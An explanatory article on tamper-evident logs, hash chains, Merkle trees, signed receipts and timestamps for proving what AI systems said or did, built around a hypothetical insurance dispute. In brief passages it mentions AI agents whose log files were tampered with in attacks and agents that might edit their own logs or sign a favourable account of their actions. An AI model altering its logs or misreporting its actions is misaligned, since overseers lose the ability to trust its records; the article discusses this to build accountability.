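# Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic timestamps for AI model outputs

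## Why would anyone need to prove what an AI system said?

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that any later change leaves a visible trace. A cryptographic timestamp is a signed statement that a piece of data existed by a certain time. Neither technique is new, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that AI systems now take consequential, disputable actions that once came only from human operators and cloud services. The organisation that runs an AI system, its operator, usually keeps a log of what people asked the system and what it answered. The operator writes and stores this log and decides who sees it, so the best evidence is often held by the party with the most to lose from it.

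In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an insurer's AI assistant on 3 March 2026 whether their policy covers flood damage, and the assistant says it does. In September the customer's house floods and the insurer refuses the claim. The customer produces a screenshot of the March conversation, but the insurer's log of the same conversation shows the answer "not covered".

Neither the screenshot nor the insurer's log is strong evidence of what the AI system said. Anyone with a web browser can alter the text on a page before taking a screenshot. The insurer's log entry is a row in a database that its own staff can rewrite with one command, and many databases keep no record of the earlier value unless someone has set them up to. The log may be accurate and the screenshot forged, but the insurer cannot show this to anyone who does not already trust it.

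The closest real dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it said travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt's evidence was a screenshot. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and one of its representatives had already admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The dispute was therefore about whether the airline was responsible for what the chatbot said, and the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02. If there had been no such email and the airline had produced a database row with a different answer, the tribunal would have had to choose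 between the row and the screenshot, as in the insurer's case.

### What a log entry should hold

A log entry is a stored record of one event, here a question and its answer. The answer alone would settle the flood dispute if everyone trusted the record, but it would not explain why the assistant gave that answer. The reasons included things the customer never saw.

An entry needs the customer's question (the prompt), the standing instructions the insurer places before every conversation, and any passages of policy wording its software retrieved for the model, with the version of each document. An assistant given the terms of another policy could read them correctly and still mislead the customer. The entry also needs the exact model version, since suppliers replace their models, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. Under common settings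 the same model can answer "covered" on one run and "not covered" on the next, so the insurer cannot settle the matter in September by asking the assistant again. The entry must also record the output, word for word as the customer received it, the time, and identifiers for the user and the operator.

If the insurer rents its model from a supplier, some of this information is outside its own systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a legal checklist for hiring software that covers whether the log records each call to an outside AI component, the response, and the version that produced it.

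Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar scenario in which a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators want the model version, prompt templates and generation settings, along with approval records showing who released that version to customers and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, they write. They propose a common set of fields for every event, covering its time and type, the actor, the model and the deployment, plus a free field for details. They concede that such a trail establishes the order of events but leaves causes to interpretation. The insurer might show that new instructions went live on 1 March and that the wrong answer followed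 on 3 March, without showing that the instructions caused the answer.

An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as email or file access, needs a longer entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues list eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the code
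- who delegated the task

They deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and partly because providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

A constructed example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one log field can matter. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address, and the log entry contains the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and a confirmation from the agent's chat window. The entry doesn't refer to a permission from the firm's authorization server, the separate system that issues permissions, and that server's own log doesn't contain one either. An entry reading "email sent, user confirmed" would have hidden the missing permission.

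### Who can change an ordinary log

An ordinary log is a text file or a database table, and anyone with permission to add entries can often change them. In the flood case, the obvious suspect is the insurer, which runs the system and could avoid paying a claim by changing one word. But the insurer could also be the victim. An engineer whose careless instruction caused the wrong answer has a reason to hide it from the insurer, and an intruder may want to remove traces of a break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that such an attacker can edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different versions of the log to different people.

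The agent itself could also edit the logs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four popular agents that people run on their own machines, and tampered with the log files of three of them. Records can also be lost by accident. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an hour of the authorization server's log disappears during a move to new storage.

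The usual defence is access control, which limits who may write to the log and helps against intruders and some insiders. The recruitment checklist goes further and includes a question about whether anything detects "unauthorized modification or deletion of log entries". But a customer in a dispute with the insurer fears an edit ordered by the insurer's management, and that edit would be authorised. Bindschaedler and colleagues make a related complaint about today's monitoring tools for agent developers, which help a cooperative operator find faults but are designed for a single party that both produces and reads the records.

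### Five claims about one entry

If the insurer tells a court "our log proves it", it is making five claims, each of which needs its own evidence and can fail separately.

| Claim | What it means for the entry of 3 March | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entry since the system stored it | In September an employee replaces "covered" with "not covered" |
| Authenticity | The entry comes from the insurer | A customer types up a transcript and passes it off as the insurer's |
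| Existence by a given time | The entry already existed in March | The insurer writes a new entry in September and dates it 3 March |
| Completeness | The log contains every relevant exchange | The customer asked twice, and the log holds only the second answer |
| Truth | The entry matches what the assistant displayed | The software displayed "covered" and stored "not covered" |

Zhao and colleagues borrow a long-standing distinction from an international auditing standard. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the books contain every event. An auditor can check every invoice in a ledger and still not find the ones that nobody entered. Similarly, no field in an AI log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* expressly excludes completeness from its design goals, and its guarantees begin only once an event reaches the recorder.

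People most often confuse a log's integrity with its truth. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, record false entries. The harness protected the log with a hash chain, which links entries so that later edits show. The chain still passed every check, because it protects false entries from later edits just as it protects accurate ones. Dai and colleagues use the courtroom word "hearsay" for a record that only its own writer vouches for. By that measure, the insurer's log is hearsay even if nobody has changed it since March. The customer's screenshot is weak evidence, but it has the advantage of coming from someone other than the insurer.

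A log entry is true if it matches the conversation, even if the AI's answer about the insurance policy was wrong. The screenshot in the Air Canada dispute, for example, accurately recorded a wrong answer.

### Hashes

Most of the techniques that support these claims rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data, called a hash, which has the same length whether the data is one word or a whole database. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end of the sentence it begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

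Suppose that on 3 March someone outside the insurer had recorded the hash of the log entry. In September anyone could compute the entry's hash again, and a mismatch would show that the entry had changed. The outsider would not need to have seen the conversation. If the insurer stored the hash beside the entry instead, whoever edited the entry could replace the hash with a new one in a fraction of a second.

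Some designs store hashes in place of text. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests that an agent's log record hashes of inputs and outputs where the raw content is sensitive. This protects privacy, but in the flood dispute the insurer would hold just the hash, which is useful only if somebody can produce the exact text to check against it. The customer could retype the answer from the screenshot, but one misplaced space would produce a different hash.

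### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer makes signatures with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. In practice, the signer usually signs the hash of the data.

A small example shows how the insurer could sign a log entry with the RSA method. Its public key is the pair 33 and 3, its secret key is 7, and the hash of the entry is 4. To sign, the insurer's computer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the customer's lawyer raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the entry so that its hash became 5, the check would still give 4, and the mismatch would reveal the change. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and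 their security depends on how hard it is to split the large number into its factors. The factors of 33 are 3 and 11, and anyone who knows them can work out the secret key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact data, but it doesn't reliably show when. It also doesn't stop the insurer from signing a second, edited entry in September, since the insurer still has the key. Signatures help most against a signer who wants to disown something. If the assistant had sent the customer a signed copy of its answer in March, the insurer would have to argue that someone had stolen its key or broken the signature method in order to call that copy a forgery.

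The second excuse became more plausible in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any broken algorithm, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had tried to interpret a warning from the US National Security Agency. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie the signature method Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda sees no new concern about ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method. He inferred this from the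 warning, and the agency has not said it directly. His summary does not list any hash function as broken or weakened.

The main worry for logs is how long their signatures stay secure. A dispute over an answer from 2026 may reach a court in 2030, and if anyone can forge the signature by then, it would prove little by itself. An operator starting a signed log now has good reason to use a post-quantum signature method from the first entry.

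### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Zhao and colleagues include "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and they say no evidence can establish the tamper-proof part. A tamper-proof log would be impossible to change, but whoever controls the disk can overwrite or destroy the log, and no mathematics prevents that. A tamper-evident log offers a weaker guarantee. People can still alter it, but the change will show, like a broken paper seal on a medicine bottle.

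Only someone who checks the log and has something to compare it with can detect tampering. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask that another party hold a checkpoint, a signed hash that commits to the whole log up to a given moment. Even then, if the check fails for the entry of 3 March, the customer learns only that the entry has changed, not what it originally said or who changed it. The screenshot would look a good deal more credible, but the customer would still have to argue the case.

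Bindschaedler and colleagues, following earlier work by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, accept that once an intruder fully controls the machine, nothing guarantees the truth of the entries it writes from then on. Entries logged before the break-in can remain safe if their hashes had already been sent off-site. Sending hashes more often reduces how much history an intruder can rewrite.

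## How do hash chains and signatures reveal that a log was changed?

An outsider who keeps the hash of one log entry can later show that the entry has changed. Keeping a separate hash for every entry would be burdensome and would not show that the insurer had reordered the log. A hash chain links the entries so that one short hash depends on all of them and their order.

### One spelling for every entry

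Before a computer can hash an entry, it has to turn the entry into a fixed sequence of bytes. Most logging software uses JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, and JSON allows many spellings of the same entry. To most programs, these two lines mean the same thing:

- `{"answer":"covered","limit":50000}`
- `{"limit": 50000.0, "answer": "covered"}`

Two log entries can record the same answer but have different hashes because their field order, spacing or number format differs. If an insurer moved its log to a new database that rewrote each line in its own style, every later hash check would fail, even though nobody had changed an answer.

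If a signed record repeats a name, software can read it in two ways. In `{"answer":"covered","answer":"not covered"}`, some JSON software reads the first value and some reads the last, so one valid signature could support both the customer's account and the insurer's. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of requests to AI models and requires checking software to reject any record with repeated names. It also specifies how to write accented letters, because common JSON programs disagree on whether to write them directly or as escape codes.

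One remedy is to agree on a single way to write each entry. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* sorts the field names and writes numbers the way JavaScript does. Instead of JSON, Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a binary format with strict rules for field order and numbers. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, uses a simpler method for the chain. Each entry contains the hash of the previous line exactly as it stands in the file, and the checking software must not reformat that line before hashing it. Different programs can then check the chain without a shared format for writing entries, but the operator has to preserve the file byte for byte through every backup and export.

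### Linking the entries

A hash chain computes the hash for each entry as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. To get the hash for entry 3, for example, the computer joins the hash for entry 2 to the text of entry 3 and hashes the result. The hash for entry 2 depends on entry 1, so the hash for entry 3 depends on all three entries.

The first entry has no predecessor, so it needs a fixed starting value. In a small working example, Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS". Their checking program replays the chain from there and reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

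In a toy version of the check, the insurer's log has four entries, and each entry's text corresponds to a number. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and dividing by 97. The starting value is 0. Entry 2 is the flood answer, and its number is 45 if the text is "covered" and 71 if it is "not covered".

| Entry | Entry's number | Hash in March | Hash after someone edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain |
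|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45, later 71 | 32 | 58 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 53 |

In September an employee changes entry 2 to "not covered" and leaves the stored hashes alone. Anyone who checks the log computes 7 × 12 + 71 = 155, which leaves a remainder of 58. The stored hash is 32, so the check fails at entry 2. If the employee replaces 32 with 58, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because 7 × 58 + 30 leaves a remainder of 48 and the stored hash is 60. If the employee also replaces 60 with 48 and 40 with 53, the check passes for the whole chain.

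Rebuilding a real chain is almost as easy, since anyone can compute SHA-256. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that a small logging library for AI-assisted work took about 39 microseconds to add an entry to a chain of 100,000. At that speed, someone could rebuild the chain in about four seconds.

### Signed checkpoints

Rebuilding the chain changed the final hash from 40 to 53, and someone who had written down 40 in March would notice. To make a checkpoint, the insurer signs the latest hash (40) and the number of entries (4) and gives the result to an outsider. The signature makes it hard for the insurer to disown the hash later. The outsider doesn't need a copy of the log. One checkpoint covers every entry up to that point, so a checkpoint from before entry 2 would not help the customer.

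The number of entries matters because a hash chain alone doesn't show whether entries were removed from its end. If the insurer deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two still form a valid chain, and Sahu warns that nothing in them reveals the omission. The checkpoint reveals it by recording that the log had four entries.

The outsider must also be independent. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, whose plan relies on a witness, a party that regularly stores the record count and the latest hash. A company that runs its own witness can check its log, but its customers can't rely on that check, because the company could also rewrite the witness's copy.

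### What survives a break-in

An intruder can rewrite everything logged since the last checkpoint without leaving a trace. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, closed much of this gap for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted computer. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of electronic wallets that report to a bank.

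The logging machine and the trusted computer start with a shared secret key. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

1. It extends the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code on the new chain value. Only someone with that key can make or check the code.
3. It hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. The intruder can't reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, so they can't forge codes for earlier entries. They can still delete entries, but the trusted computer can compute every key from the first one, so it will find the gap at the next contact. The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

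Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion, rather than just detecting it, requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

Their design assumes that the owner of the trusted computer is honest. If the insurer's own staff run both machines, they have the first key and can use it to compute all the later keys and rebuild the log with valid codes. The method would protect the insurer from an outside intruder, but it would protect the customer only if someone else ran the trusted computer. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines write each other's latest chain values into their own logs. An insurer that swapped values with another company could not rewrite its past entries without that company's help.

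### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint, someone needs the data for every entry between the two. The insurer may have logged a million answers since the one the customer wants to check. A Merkle tree lets the customer check that answer with a small number of hashes.

To build a Merkle tree, the computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. If four entries have the hashes a, b, c and d, the computer hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the top hash, which the insurer signs as its checkpoint.

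An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log that a checkpoint summarizes. To prove that entry 2 is in the log without showing the other three entries, the insurer gives the customer the entry's text and the two hashes a and cd. The customer hashes the text to get b, hashes a and b together to get ab, and then hashes ab and cd together. If the result equals the top hash in the checkpoint, entry 2 is in the log with exactly that wording.

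The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each doubling of the log adds one level. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof is 640 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an outsider has a checkpoint from when the log had three entries and another from when it had four. The insurer supplies the three hashes ab, c and d. The outsider combines ab with c, which must give the older top hash, then combines c with d, and ab with the result, which must give the newer top hash. If someone changed entry 2 between the two checkpoints, no single value of ab can satisfy both checks. *Certificate Transparency Version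 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of web certificates, states that the proof never needs more than one hash beyond the number of levels. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Laurie and colleagues also put one byte in front of the data when hashing an entry and a different byte when hashing a pair of hashes. Otherwise someone could present the joined hashes a and b as the text of an entry, and the proof would still work.

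Checking a Merkle tree takes less computation than checking a chain, but someone who controls the machine can rebuild either one. In *Right to History*, Zhang states that the paper's agent-logging system does not defend against an attacker with full administrator rights, who could stop the system, edit the stored records and build a new tree.

### Why someone has to check

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the kind of tree that Laurie and colleagues later adopted with small changes. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, Crosby and Wallach assumed that the party writing the log may be dishonest from the first entry, which fits the flood dispute better.

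Their prototype held 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of that size, a hash chain needs 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The tree needed about 3 kilobytes, which is more than 27 hashes would take up, partly because the prototype's proofs also lead to the newest entry. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware made the signatures, so signing took most of the processing time.

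Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it, whatever its structure. In their design, whoever submits an event receives a signed checkpoint and must immediately pass it to an auditor, who demands consistency proofs from the logger. At least one auditor has to be honest. Auditors can check a random sample of the checkpoints, which would catch a logger that tampers regularly. If they check one in ten, a logger that gives out 50 false checkpoints escapes detection about once in 200 times. An insurer that gives out a single false checkpoint, to the one customer with a large claim, escapes nine times out of ten, so that customer has good reason to ask for the checkpoint to be checked.

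The same paper extends the tree so that an auditor can search it. Entries carry labels, such as "important", and a pair carries a label if either of its members does. The labels are part of the hashes. An auditor who asks for all important entries can confirm that the list includes every entry with that label, because the hashes must show that any branch left out lacks it. A company can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

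### How well do the detectors work?

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in a recorder for AI agents. It stores each event's full content separately and chains small records that contain the hash of that content. Every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and hashes the tree's top hash together with the previous batch's result, so that a missing batch can be detected. It then anchors the result by storing it where the operator can't change it, in this case on a public blockchain.

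They tested five configurations of the system, each adding one layer to the last, by attacking a log of 10,000 simulated events in each. The attacks changed, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions, or created a forked log, which is a second version that shares its early entries with the original and then diverges.

| Configuration | Typical time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
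|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed fields in CBOR | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle trees added | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Anchoring added | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, including the 20 microseconds that plain logging takes. One event in every hundred takes longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to build the tree and sign the blockchain transaction. These times come from a single computer running Python, mostly on simulated work. On 38 real events from a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to plain logging. Both figures are tiny compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.

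The chain's 90% detection rate depends on which entries were attacked. The chain caught nine of the ten attacks and missed the one on the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. An attack on a random entry out of 10,000 would almost never hit the last one, but an attacker who edits each entry as soon as the system writes it would succeed every time. Merkle trees caught changes to the last entry too, because each finished batch locks in the hashes of all its entries.

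Forks went undetected in every configuration without anchoring, since both versions of a forked log are internally valid. This matters most for the flood dispute, because an insurer that rebuilds its log in September has in effect created a fork, and only a comparison with a value outside the insurer's control can expose it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the forked version with anchored values from the original, and every forked batch failed to match.

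Nakrani ran a larger test on AuditWeave, with 500 random trials each of editing an entry, swapping two entries, deleting one and inserting a forged one. The check caught all 2,000 changes. Nakrani acknowledges that this follows from the construction and that the trials only confirm that the software works as intended. An edit changes the entry's hash, and a deletion leaves the next entry with the hash of a predecessor that is no longer there. If the attacker leaves the other entries alone, such a check can miss a change at the end of the chain, where no later entry exposes it, but elsewhere it could miss one only if two different texts had the same SHA-256 hash or the program had a bug.

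*RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested more kinds of tampering by altering 195 accounts of what AI agents had done, for instance cutting off the end of an account or replacing one run's records with another's. In 8,400 audits of altered accounts, the checking program never wrongly confirmed a finding. It returns "unknown" when the chain is broken.

These detection rates don't measure how often the truth would come out in a real dispute. In Nakrani's trials, the attacker changes the stored log and leaves the rest of the chain as it was. An insurer that wants to avoid a claim has the software and time to rebuild the chain, and Nakrani states that AuditWeave does not defend against this on its own. A test closer to the flood case would let the operator change the log at will and give the checker only what a customer would have. The fork test comes closest to this.

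### Competing formats for receipts

A checkpoint protects the whole log, while a receipt gives the other party a signed record of a single interaction. Several people have proposed receipt formats for AI agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless the author updates them.

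*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) is one of the more developed proposals. A receipt in this format contains a payload that describes a decision and a signature over that payload, and it can also link to the previous receipt. Farley also supports an older, flat layout. Signers compute the signature over different bytes in each layout, so software has to identify the layout before it can check a receipt. The IETF's document tracker listed the June version as an individual submission with no publication stream, which means that it had no formal backing from the IETF.

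Other proposals build on that draft or compete with it. Marques's *An IETF profile for AI agent compliance receipts* makes some of Farley's optional fields compulsory, with European rules on AI and on the resilience of financial firms in mind. Toraman's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) builds on SCITT, an IETF design in which an outside service registers signed statements. xkumakichi's *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (2026) lets the party that called a tool also sign the receipt. Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (2026) has the user sign the agent's permissions before the agent starts work. Sahu lists seven other drafts with signed or chained records of agent actions, and acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such records is new.

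| Draft | What a receipt records | Who signs it | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | Whether an agent may use a tool | The issuer, typically a program between the agent and its tools | 2 March 2027 |
| Sahu | An action an agent attempted, and whether it succeeded | A control program running beside the agent | 17 February 2027 |
| Chueayen | Whether a request to a model went ahead | The issuer | 9 February 2027 |
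| xkumakichi | A tool call, with identifiers for its inputs and outputs | The agent, and optionally the caller | 21 December 2026 |
| Nelson | What the user allowed an agent to do | The user | 15 December 2026 |

These formats mostly record what agents may do and have done, so they are less suited to a dispute about what a chatbot said. A receipt in Chueayen's format would contain the hash of the customer's question and the outcome "ALLOWED", but nothing about the answer. It would prove that the insurer's system passed the question to a model. The formats from Farley, Sahu and xkumakichi allow a hash of the output, which would be enough to verify the answer if the customer had kept the exact text.

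### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who obtains the insurer's secret key can edit the log and re-sign it from any point onwards, and Sahu points out that nothing in the format would reveal the change. Sahu therefore gives the key to the control program and not to the agent, so that a misbehaving agent can't sign a more favourable account of its actions. Specialised hardware can make a key hard to copy, but the hardware will still sign whatever the insurer's software sends it.

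A checker also needs to know whose key it is. Each receipt in Chueayen's and Sahu's formats includes a public key. A forger could create a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt and include the matching public key, and the signature would be valid. The customer's lawyer has to get the insurer's public key from somewhere else, such as a published list, and compare it with the one in the receipt. Farley applies the same rule to any outside authority that a receipt names in support of a decision, since whoever signs the receipt also writes that name.

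All three authors rely on Ed25519, the signature method that Valsorda now suspects is weak. Farley allows other methods, and Chueayen leaves a post-quantum method to a possible later version of the format. A hash chain is less vulnerable because it relies only on the hash function. If a customer's lawyer received the value 40 in March, the lawyer could still use it to show that the log was edited, even after someone learned to forge Ed25519 signatures. However, the insurer could claim that somebody else made the checkpoint.

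In the flood case the insurer already has the signing key, so nobody needs to steal it. Schneier and Kelsey's method of erasing old keys doesn't help either if the insurer kept a copy of the first one. The insurer could not forge an entry alone if another party's signature were also required. Under xkumakichi's format, a customer's software could co-sign the answer on 3 March, and the insurer could not later produce a different version with both signatures. Few customers have signing keys today, so their app or browser would have to manage one for them.

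A stolen key also casts doubt on older records. Suppose someone steals the insurer's key in 2027 and signs a receipt dated 3 March 2026. The forgery looks just like a genuine receipt from that day, because in Chueayen's format the signer also chooses the date. Once the theft is known, the insurer could dismiss the customer's genuine receipt as a forgery, and the signature alone could not show whether it was.

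## How can anyone show when an output was recorded?

The date in a log entry comes from the operator's computer, and the operator can set that computer's clock. A hash chain fixes the order of the entries but not their dates, so an insurer that rebuilt the whole chain in September could give every entry a plausible date and sign the result with its own key.

People who needed to date paper records relied on an outsider. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) gives the example of an inventor's notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages that a notary stamps regularly. Tampering would leave marks on the paper, and the notary has no stake in any dispute. A digital file can be changed without leaving such marks, so the outsider has to timestamp the data itself.

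The simplest way is to send every document to an outside service, which stores a copy with the date. But the service could then read everything, would need a lot of storage and might lose its copy. Haber and Stornetta instead proposed sending only the document's hash. The service returns a signed statement of the hash and the time, and the client keeps that statement. The service could still lie about the time.

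### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the time it received it. The usual procedure is an internet standard known as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out:

1. The insurer's software sends the authority a hash of the log entry, or of a checkpoint for the whole log. It names the hash function and usually adds a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
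2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It never sees the entry.
3. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time, a unique serial number, a reference to its published policy and the nonce. The token can also state how accurate the time is.
4. The insurer's software checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, which shows that the reply isn't a replay of an old one.

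If a token gives the time as 14:05:20 with an accuracy of one second, the authority made it between 14:05:19 and 14:05:21. By default, a checker can put two tokens in order only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. This limit matters mainly when comparing the insurer's log with another party's, because the hash chain already orders the entries within one log.

Tokens also help if someone steals the insurer's signing key in 2027 and forges a receipt with an earlier date. A customer who had the genuine receipt timestamped in March 2026 can show that its signature existed before the theft. The thief can write any date on the forgery but can't get a 2026 token for it. Adams and colleagues advise getting the token within minutes or hours of signing.

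The authority's key is now the weak point. Anyone who steals it can make tokens with any date, so nobody can rely on any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that clients get tokens from two authorities. They also allow an organisation to run an authority for internal use, but a token from the insurer's own authority would give the customer no better evidence than the insurer's clock does.

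### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that could not issue a false date even if its operator wanted to. In their design, each certificate contains details of the previous request, including its hash. If the insurer makes request 500, its certificate contains the hash from request 499, and certificate 501 will contain the insurer's hash. The service also tells the insurer who made request 501.

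A lawyer who doubts the date can ask client 501 for its certificate, then client 502, and so on. The service can't backdate a new entry to March, because other clients already hold the certificates that would have to include it. It can't postdate one to next week either, because the entry's certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. It could cheat only by inventing a chain of false certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

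This works only if clients keep their certificates. Haber and Stornetta therefore suggest linking each certificate to several neighbours, so that the trail can still be followed if a few are missing. They also describe a scheme with no central service, where the document's hash determines which clients must witness it. If half of all clients were willing to lie and each hash selected 60 witnesses, a forger would have to try about 2⁶⁰ versions of the document, more than a billion billion, to find one that selected only liars.

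*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a tree of hashes and proposed printing each day's top hash in a newspaper. Libraries in many places keep old newspapers, so nobody could quietly change the printed value. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a weekly version, in which the timestamping company publishes a hash in *The New York Times* that covers all the week's timestamps. Customers can check a timestamp against that hash without the company's help, but until the newspaper is printed they depend on Surety's records for that week.

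### Public blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend in blocks of transactions. Each block contains a time and the hash of the previous block. Someone who wanted to rewrite an old Bitcoin block would have to redo the computing work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network. Putting a hash in a Bitcoin transaction is therefore like printing it in a newspaper that comes out about every ten minutes.

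Bitcoin timestamps are less precise than those from a timestamp authority, because the time in a block can be off by two or three hours. That is precise enough to distinguish March from September, but may not show which of two events on the same afternoon came first.

A separate Bitcoin transaction for every log entry would be slow and expensive. OpenTimestamps, a free system for timestamping files on Bitcoin, combines hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and puts only the top hash in a transaction. Each user keeps the few hashes that connect their file to the top hash, along with those that connect the transaction to its block.

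Users get a reply within about a second, but Bitcoin can take hours to confirm the transaction. Until then, users depend on OpenTimestamps' servers to complete the timestamp. A server that fails could lose a timestamp, but it couldn't backdate one, because the date comes from Bitcoin.

The choice of blockchain matters. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other chains have had several.

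### What a timestamp proves

All of these methods prove that data existed no later than a certain time. If the insurer had a March timestamp for the entry "not covered", it could show that nobody had written the entry in September. The timestamp would not show that the entry was accurate. It also would not show that anyone wrote the entry in March, because older data can receive a new timestamp.

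Timestamping would still help the insurer, because in March nobody knew that this customer's house would flood. Haber and Stornetta call such records "tamper-unpredictable", meaning that the motive or knowledge needed to falsify them arises only long after they are created. An insurer that timestamps every answer when it is recorded would have to guess then which ones to falsify.

The insurer could get around this by timestamping both a "covered" and a "not covered" version of the entry in March, then producing whichever it preferred in September. The authority would not notice, since it sees only hashes. A single log with one checkpoint a day makes this harder, provided that everyone sees the same checkpoint.

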